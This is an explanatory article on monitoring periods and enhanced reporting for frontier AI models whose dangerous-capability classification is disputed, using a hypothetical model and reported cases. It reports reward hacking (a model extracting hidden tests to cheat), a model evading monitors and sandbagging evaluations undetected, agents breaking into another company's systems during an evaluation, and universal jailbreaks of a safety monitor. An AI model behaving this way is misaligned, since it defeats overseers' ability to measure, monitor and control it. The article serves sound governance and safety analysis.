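# Monitoring periods and enhanced reporting when an AI model's capabilities are in dispute

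## Capability thresholds and monitoring periods

A monitoring period is a fixed time during which a developer or public authority watches an AI model closely and reports on it more fully than usual, because informed people disagree about whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability. At the end of the period, someone decides whether it has. The idea comes from how companies, and lately governments, handle frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They describe in advance a level of ability that would call for stronger protections, test each model against that description, and act on the result. This works when the result is clear, but when it isn't, the developer still has the model and customers may already be using it.

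### Thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of capability described in advance. Developers began to publish policies built on such thresholds in late 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had similar policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR. Public authorities have also adopted the approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

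Companies arrive at a threshold by working backwards from a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and sets out which abilities in a model would open a path to it. For cybersecurity it has two levels. A model is at the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that now keep cyberattacks from growing in scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

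- with tools but without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know of) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them;
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

There is no number in that definition. Somebody has to judge how many systems are "many".

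Most frameworks also contain a second sort of threshold, which concerns whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates this from the capability threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer must still work out whether its safeguards are good enough for release or further training. Two people can agree that a model writes dangerous exploits and disagree about whether its filters will block them. A monitoring period is for disputes about the capability, not the safeguards, though the same people will often be arguing about both at once.

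### From a test to a classification

A capability classification is a judgement that a model is above or below a threshold. People make this judgement by interpreting the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do in some field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches. In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that its developer already considers safe. If the new model does consistently worse, they can stop the assessment there. In a bottleneck assessment, testers look for an ability that experts think an attacker would need but lack, such as laboratory skill for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of an attack in safe imitation, with and without the model, and testers measure how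 much the model raises their success rate.

Testers can use the three in that order, moving to the next when one fails to clear the model, although the Forum adds that real assessments are often messier. This matters for monitoring periods because doubtful cases take longer to assess. A quick first comparison is enough to clear a model well below a threshold, but a model close to it needs expert-led work and studies with human participants.

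Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Better instructions, more attempts or better tools can raise a score without any change to the model. So success in a test shows that a model has an ability, but failure does not rule it out. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a commitment on elicitation. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, the company assesses a model "with maximum elicitation in mind", together with the software and tools it would be used with, and typically in a version without safety mitigations. OpenAI also allows for sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than under real conditions. Its testers are then to find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have done.

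OpenAI and Meta then rely on their own people to classify their models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level.

On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the final determination that Astra met the Critical threshold.

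The evidence behind the second announcement shows how far a benchmark score is from a classification. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have met the answers in training, and built a fresh set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests it also produced working chains of exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Only the unreported flaws and the expert-led work come near the wording of the threshold, which is about zero-days in well-defended systems. The perfect score on known flaws, however striking, does not. (The whole account is OpenAI's own.)

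### What a classification triggers

The Frontier Model Forum describes these frameworks as "if-then" structures, in which certain duties follow if a model has a given capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs tighter security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. Meta's framework is similar. Meta may release a model rated "moderate or lower", but it may release a "high" model only after mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate. For a "critical" model, it must also show that catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels before it develops the model further. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine set conditions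 for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

Much therefore depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the frameworks' if-then commitments apply most clearly when it has. They apply less clearly when a developer can't rule it out. OpenAI faced this uncertainty in August and acted while testing continued, pausing the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extending its monitoring. This is close to provisional classification, in which a developer treats a model as above a threshold because nobody has shown that it is below. Provisional classification is one way to manage the time between an inconclusive test and a decision, and it can form part of a monitoring period.

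### The five parts of a monitoring period

Suppose a company has built Larch, a general-purpose model that is good at programming. The company's own tests put Larch below its critical threshold for cyberattacks, but a government institute has tested the same model and thinks it may be above. Neither side can show that the other is wrong, so Larch's classification is disputed and the model enters a monitoring period, which has five parts.

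1. A starting event. On 1 March the institute delivers a written finding that it cannot exclude the critical level. Without a named event of this kind, the period would begin whenever somebody felt uneasy enough.
2. Interim conditions, which are limits on the use of the model, or safeguards on it, that hold only during the period. Larch stays available to customers whom the company has vetted, and the company cuts off its access to outside networks.
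3. Reports. Every two weeks the company sends the institute its new test results, a count of blocked requests and an account of any incident. Its own policy would ordinarily have required one report, at release. Reports that are more frequent, fuller or better checked than the ordinary rules require are enhanced reporting.
4. A length. Larch's period lasts 90 days and ends on 30 May.
5. An expiry rule, which fixes what happens if 30 May arrives and nobody has decided. Under one such rule the company must treat Larch as above the threshold until somebody shows otherwise. Under another the interim conditions lapse and Larch goes on general sale.

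The expiry rule is the easiest part to leave out, since everyone expects to have decided by 30 May. But if the two sides still disagree on that date, the rule determines the outcome.

No known law, executive order or company framework has all five parts. METR found nine elements common among company policies, including thresholds, elicitation, the timing of evaluations and conditions for halting work, but not a fixed monitoring period for a model whose capabilities are in dispute. This doesn't prove that no company has such a period, because a list of common elements could miss a clause that only one company had, and companies, including Meta, have revised their policies since METR read them.

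Astra's case has some of the parts of a monitoring period. The finding of 7 August was the starting event, and the paused work and added monitoring were interim conditions. The further accounts OpenAI published on 18 August and 1 September were reports of a kind, though OpenAI chose when to publish them and what to include. The announcement of 7 August set no length or expiry rule. OpenAI reached its decision after 25 days, but if the tests had stayed ambiguous, nothing in that announcement would have required it to decide by any particular date.

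### Four things it resembles

Larch would be monitored even if nobody disputed its classification. Developers routinely run automatic detectors on their models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring among the company's protections from training through deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

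Permanent monitoring is meant to catch harm as it happens, for as long as the model runs. Larch's monitoring period is meant to settle which side of a threshold the model is on, and it ends when somebody has done so. The same detectors can serve both purposes, and one kind of monitoring can turn into the other. On 7 August OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools because of doubt about the model. By 1 September the doubt was gone, and the company was preparing to monitor Astra-class models after release as well.

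A staged release can look even more like a monitoring period from the outside. Suppose that Larch's maker, with no dispute expected, offers the model to one user in twenty for a month because it is short of servers or wants to see whether people prefer Larch to the old model. Meta calls releases to a limited percentage of users before general availability "controlled deployments", and gives A/B testing (showing two groups different versions) as an example. The stage is commercial if the next group of users would get access because of spare capacity or good customer figures. In Larch's monitoring period, their access would depend on a finding about what the model can do in a cyberattack. A commercial stage can still yield evidence about safety. Meta commits to running a preliminary assessment before a controlled deployment that is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in an area of catastrophic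 risk, and to publishing what it learned at full release.

Caution alone does not make a staged release a monitoring period either. For safety, OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and widen access for defensive work later. But it had already classified Astra as Critical, and the only open question was how to release it.

A pause in training stops work on a model, whereas a monitoring period limits its use and places it under observation. If Larch's maker halted the training of Larch's successor for a month but kept selling Larch without conditions, the pause would not help settle the dispute about Larch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did so because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and because its agents had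 broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. It used the time to harden its research environments and widen its monitoring. OpenAI held back one large run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Resuming training therefore depended on the state of the company's defences, while the classification of Astra, four days later, was based on the evaluations. The two measures can still help each other. If Larch's maker stops changing Larch during the 90 days, the institute's March and May results will be about the same model.

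Larch will also have gone through the reviews required of every new model. Meta has a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Any new model needs such a review and must wait until it has passed. A monitoring period begins only when a model is in dispute, and Larch may remain in limited use during it. The dispute will often come to light in the review. Larch's maker held its review in February, read the test results as clearing the model, and sent them to the institute, which read them differently.

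Later in 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt such gates. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each of a series of shared capability thresholds. The proposal is not binding. If the industry did adopt it, Larch's maker and the institute would have a common threshold, but they would still need some way to proceed while they disagreed about whether Larch had crossed it.

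## Why classifications are disputed

Suppose that Larch's maker and the institute meet on 1 March to work out exactly where they disagree. They may have run the same test and scored it differently. They may agree on the score, but the institute may think that an attacker with better tools would get more out of Larch than either of them did. They may agree on that too, but disagree about whether a model that does well in a test would make much difference to a real attack. Or they may agree about everything Larch can do and what would follow from it, but disagree about whether that fits the threshold's description.

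Disputes over classification concern measurement, elicitation, real-world effect or the threshold itself, and a single case often involves several of these. It helps to identify which ones are involved before starting a 90-day monitoring period, because ninety days can produce useful evidence on some of these questions but none on others.

### Scoring the test

METR's time horizon is a widely shared measure of what AI models can do. METR gives a model tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

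In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a figure, because the result depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

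| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Each of these methods has a problem. METR's standard practice is to count the attempts as failures, but this may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly and happened to find a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do, although its ability to get at hidden files is itself relevant to the risk of cyberattacks. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

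METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and tasks become scarce well before that point. The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could give Sol the same tasks and see it cheat more or less often.

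METR still reached a view on the threshold. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement is probably sensible, but it depends on the developer's own numbers and on an extrapolation. METR also noted that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, though it says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. A government institute that already doubted OpenAI would not have had to accept the numbers, the extrapolation or METR's assurance about the review.

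Testers can usually resolve a dispute over scoring with more work. They can agree on a rule for cheating before the next run, fix the bugs the model exploited, and write longer tasks. Results can hold up when the test changes, provided the models' abilities are within the range the test can measure. When METR (2026) introduced the suite it later used for Sol, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

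A model at the edge of the range that existing tests can measure needs harder tests, which take time to build. METR published an update on 20 November, almost five months after the Sol evaluation. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By then OpenAI had classified a newer model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Time therefore helps with a measurement dispute if the tests improve while the model stays the same. Larch's maker can keep the model the same by not changing it for 90 days.

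### Getting more out of the model

Suppose both sides accept that Larch failed the test. The institute still worries that somebody else could make it pass with more effort or better equipment. This worry is hard to dismiss because users can keep improving a model's performance after its release.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways this happens. (They work at Google DeepMind, itself a developer, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI.) One is using more computation each time the model runs. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts in parallel and combine them. With one such technique, a small open model called Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as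 many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

People can also build a system around the model by giving it tools, better instructions, or a scaffold, which is software that organises the model's work over many steps, sometimes with several copies working together. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a cyber espionage campaign. Most systems built on frontier models add nothing dangerous. But a good scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and once people know how to build it, that knowledge spreads freely.

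The third source of improvement is a restricted asset, such as a government's file of undisclosed software flaws or a classified range for practising attacks. A company can't test its model with material it isn't allowed to see. Larch's maker and a government institute could therefore disagree in good faith, because they may have tested the same model with access to different resources.

These gains also combine. An agent for finding software flaws can use its tools to recognise a weakness and extra computation to search many databases and try many exploits. Developers try to anticipate such uses before release, but experiments with scaffolds and long runs cost money, and many more people are experimenting outside the company than inside it. Goemans and colleagues also expect the problem to grow as models improve, because complex systems can gain more from an already highly competent model.

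One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can do. Big Sleep, for example, used a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues agree that the model remains important, but argue that as widely available capabilities improve, more people can achieve dangerous outcomes even if the best performance does not improve.

The objection makes it likely that Larch's capabilities have a limit, but neither side knows where that limit is, and it may be above the threshold.

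Further testing can settle this kind of dispute only by proving the institute right. If somebody builds a scaffold in April with which Larch passes the test, the institute was right. If nobody does, the maker's case gets stronger the harder people tried, but a better scaffold could still appear in June. Goemans and colleagues suggest a more manageable question. They write that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of looking for the absolute limit of a model's ability. The two sides could agree, for instance, to test whether five skilled people with a fixed computing budget can get Larch to break into a well-defended system within two months. The institute could then hire five people and have an answer by 30 May, although that answer will go out of date as tools improve.

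### From a score to real harm

A model can pass a test without being much use to anyone who wants to do harm. The best public evidence on this comes from biology, where models outperform experts on some written benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

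Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit. But people with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling.

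A developer could quote the 5.2% and a worried institute could quote the 2.62, and neither would be misreporting the trial. The trial was too small to show which reading was right. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the work was much harder than they expected. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

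Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Under the second explanation, part of the dispute is again about elicitation, although participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

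They published it on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The newest model in the trial was Claude Opus 4.1, and by then Anthropic was already writing risk reports about Opus 4.6. Such evidence therefore comes late and covers models that their developers have since replaced. Eight weeks of laboratory work would fit within Larch's 90 days, but recruitment, ethical approval and analysis probably would not, unless somebody had prepared the trial before the dispute began.

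Sometimes a few months are enough to settle a dispute. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Time helped, but someone had to run the evaluations, which are stronger evidence than a lack of reports.

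The wider argument about AI's effect on AI research continues, even though the companies produce new evidence every working day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research task that models can handle in practice. He points out that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR's November update partly supports him. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

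By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this figure is also very uncertain. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Naam had little data from Anthropic and was looking at how long a task a model can do, while METR studied how fast a company improves its models. A company could speed up considerably by using AI for many short tasks.

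METR worked on that assessment from 12 August to 29 October, almost as long as Larch's 90 days, and had far better access than most outsiders get. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic still had significant doubts about how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders who wait for the facts about a dispute like this may therefore not be allowed to see them.

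### What the threshold covers

After METR published the assessment, one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, compared it with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR had not given an official verdict. In September, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, but noted that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold in the company's policies.

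Some of the dispute is about measurement. The true figure might be 1.3 rather than 2, and METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. More data would help with both problems. But even if everyone accepted the figure of 2, the classification would depend on whether the threshold is for automating research or accelerating it. According to Infobae, METR heard that research at Anthropic proceeds mainly with AI assistance rather than fully autonomously. That would put Anthropic below a threshold for automation, though it may well be above one for acceleration. METR had raised this difference in its May review, objecting that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

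Biology has the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues write that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. A much larger trial might establish that a model makes novices exactly 1.4 times as likely to succeed. A developer could call that increase modest, and a health ministry could answer that the same increase means fourteen successful novices where there would have been ten.

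Developers' definitions leave a lot of room for this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, and the scoring involves judgement, but the criticism of the wording holds regardless of the scores. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, which refers to "many" well-defended systems, has the same weakness.

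The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Under such a rule, an unchanged model could be reclassified because a competitor released a stronger one. Classifications may also have legal consequences, because California's Senate Bill 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation.

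These differences matter most when several parties have promised to act together. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that disagreement over where thresholds lie, or whether a model has crossed one, can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. They add that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm a crossing. Suppose Larch's maker and two rivals have each agreed to hold back any model that reaches the critical level. One defines the level by the number of systems a model can break into, another by the damage that would follow, and the third by comparison with the other two. All three could honestly report that their models were below it, so none would have to hold anything back. A government with enough power can restrict a model without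 waiting for developers to agree. Buntz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that a US export-control directive was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public in June 2026.

Mengesha and colleagues would rather have governments prepare responses useful across many scenarios, so that they can act before they agree on the risk. In a pilot, most of the decision rules they tried ranked the possible responses in nearly the same order. They had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative. If a fuller study confirmed the ranking, it would help a government decide what to prepare, but Larch's maker would still not know whether Larch was above the threshold.

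More evidence can make a dispute about meaning irrelevant. If it turns out in April that Larch can break into almost every system, or almost none, the exact meaning of "many" no longer matters much. But if Larch can break into six well-defended systems out of twenty, another 90 days of monitoring will only confirm that number. Someone with the authority to interpret the threshold still has to decide whether six counts as "many", and they could have done that on 1 March.

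## Use of the model during the period

On 1 March somebody has to decide who may use Larch until 30 May, and for what. In the example, the maker kept its vetted customers and cut off outside networks, but it could have restricted use much less or much more. If the restrictions are too loose and Larch is above the threshold, people who never chose to use the model may suffer an attack. Restrictions that are too tight when Larch is below the threshold leave customers without a useful model for three months and make nobody safer.

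### Four interim conditions

The lightest condition is to monitor how people use Larch without restricting that use. Customers lose some privacy but little else, and both sides learn how people use the model. The maker pays for computing power and for staff to review what the detectors flag. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost for Astra as "significant".

Monitors may detect an attack only after it has happened. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it was monitoring its own staff's use of the model asynchronously, so the model could act without waiting for the detectors' approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concedes that this was not adequate protection against harm. The newer monitoring system for GPT-6 Astra can pause a conversation, but it also runs alongside the model's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System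 Card* (2026) acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the system intervenes.

A strong model may also evade the detectors. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded during sabotage tasks, and it remained undetected when it deliberately underperformed in evaluations. Undetected underperformance is a particular problem in a monitoring period, because the people watching Larch are also trying to find out what it can do. However, Astra was largely following instructions when it did these things, and in other tests it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions.

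A heavier condition is to limit the model, or its riskiest abilities, to selected users. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks in which OpenAI asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a software flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, the access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For authorised mock attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A defender who fails the vetting, or is still waiting for it, goes without most of the model's value for this kind of work.

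To misuse the model, an attacker has to pass the customer vetting or take over a vetted customer's account. OpenAI accepts that either could happen. Vetting also doesn't prevent harm that the model causes by itself inside the company.

The maker could instead keep Larch open to everyone but add the safeguards that its own policy requires above the threshold. These typically include training the model to refuse more requests, classifiers that block dangerous answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. They also interrupt work, some of it harmless. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stops.

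Such safeguards can block an answer before anyone sees it, but people do break them. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor that would screen its conversations. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it had other layers of protection and expected to detect people who got through. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards took months of work. If Larch's maker starts building similar safeguards on 1 March, they may be ready only as the period ends.

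The strictest condition is a halt to internal use. The other conditions can still allow the maker's staff and automated agents to run Larch, and agents in OpenAI's own evaluation broke into Hugging Face. A halt removes that danger, although somebody could still steal the model. It also deprives the maker of what may be its best programming tool. If the halt extends to testing, the two sides will know no more on 30 May than they did on 1 March. A sensible halt therefore exempts evaluations in an isolated environment.

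### Provisional classification

Ordinarily, Larch counts as below the threshold until someone shows that it is above. Provisional classification reverses this burden of proof, so Larch is treated as above the threshold in the meantime, without anyone having to claim that it is dangerous.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. Earlier models had run under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), at which Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and defends it against opportunistic theft. Opus 4 was the first to run under ASL-3, which is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, although Anthropic said it had not yet determined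 whether the model needed this level of protection.

The ASL-3 measures include classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking. Anthropic could switch to ASL-3 at release because it had prepared early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing when its most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need ASL-3.

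OpenAI reached a similar result two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as High in biology, a level defined as being able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The tests were mixed:

- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
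- On finding errors in laboratory protocols it beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the median expert.
- On troubleshooting virology experiments it did no better than earlier models.
- Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

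None of this showed that a novice could succeed, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of that. It gave the High rating because earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of improvements that each looked minor could push a model past it. A company that compares each new model only with the last might never notice that this had happened.

OpenAI then had the agent refuse requests that might help someone make a weapon, and sent potentially unsafe requests to experts for review. Fortune (2025) reports that Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to classify the model as High without definitive evidence.

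OpenAI used a more explicit procedure for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It had concluded from past incidents that a severe attack takes three skills: finding useful exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It had a test for each skill, with a minimum score. In the past, OpenAI had not given a High rating to a model that fell short on any of the tests. Even passing all three might not justify the rating, because the tests lacked the active defenders and clutter of a real network.

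GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it only matched that model on a set of professional hacking challenges, and it solved none of the long multi-stage operations in CyScenarioBench, which Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave it. OpenAI could not rule out the High level, so it treated the model as High. The company added a monitor for dangerous conversations, penalties for suspicious accounts and identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions. It also sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model, GPT-5.2.

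Readers can easily mistake a provisional rating for a finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI wrote in its own document that it cannot be certain that the model reaches that level.

The two companies also shifted the burden of proof at different points. Anthropic's rule applied to any model that the company had not cleared, so a lack of testing was enough to trigger it. OpenAI waited for evidence of capability, either a series of gains close to the threshold or a pass on all three tests. Larch's starting event, a written finding by the institute, is closer to OpenAI's approach. It avoids restricting a model merely because it hasn't been properly examined, but it works only if someone competent examines the model.

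OpenAI added safeguards for customers' use of GPT-5.3-Codex because it was uncertain about the model's capabilities, but it continued with asynchronous monitoring for internal use. It read its framework as requiring internal safeguards only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work for a long time without supervision), though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it. Six months later, OpenAI treated internal use of Astra much more cautiously.

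### Astra's 25 days

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it had expert assessments and a few days of strong results from preliminary tests. OpenAI began moving work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption that protected the model from theft. Its extended monitoring also covered training and evaluation, and included the model's written reasoning. The company also required new alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, before a version of Astra could enter internal use. Each version then had a period of restricted deployment before the company made it more widely available internally as a coding agent.

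These conditions combined safeguards for a model above the threshold with a partial halt, since OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not comply. They were easier to impose on Astra than they would be on Larch, because Astra had no customers yet.

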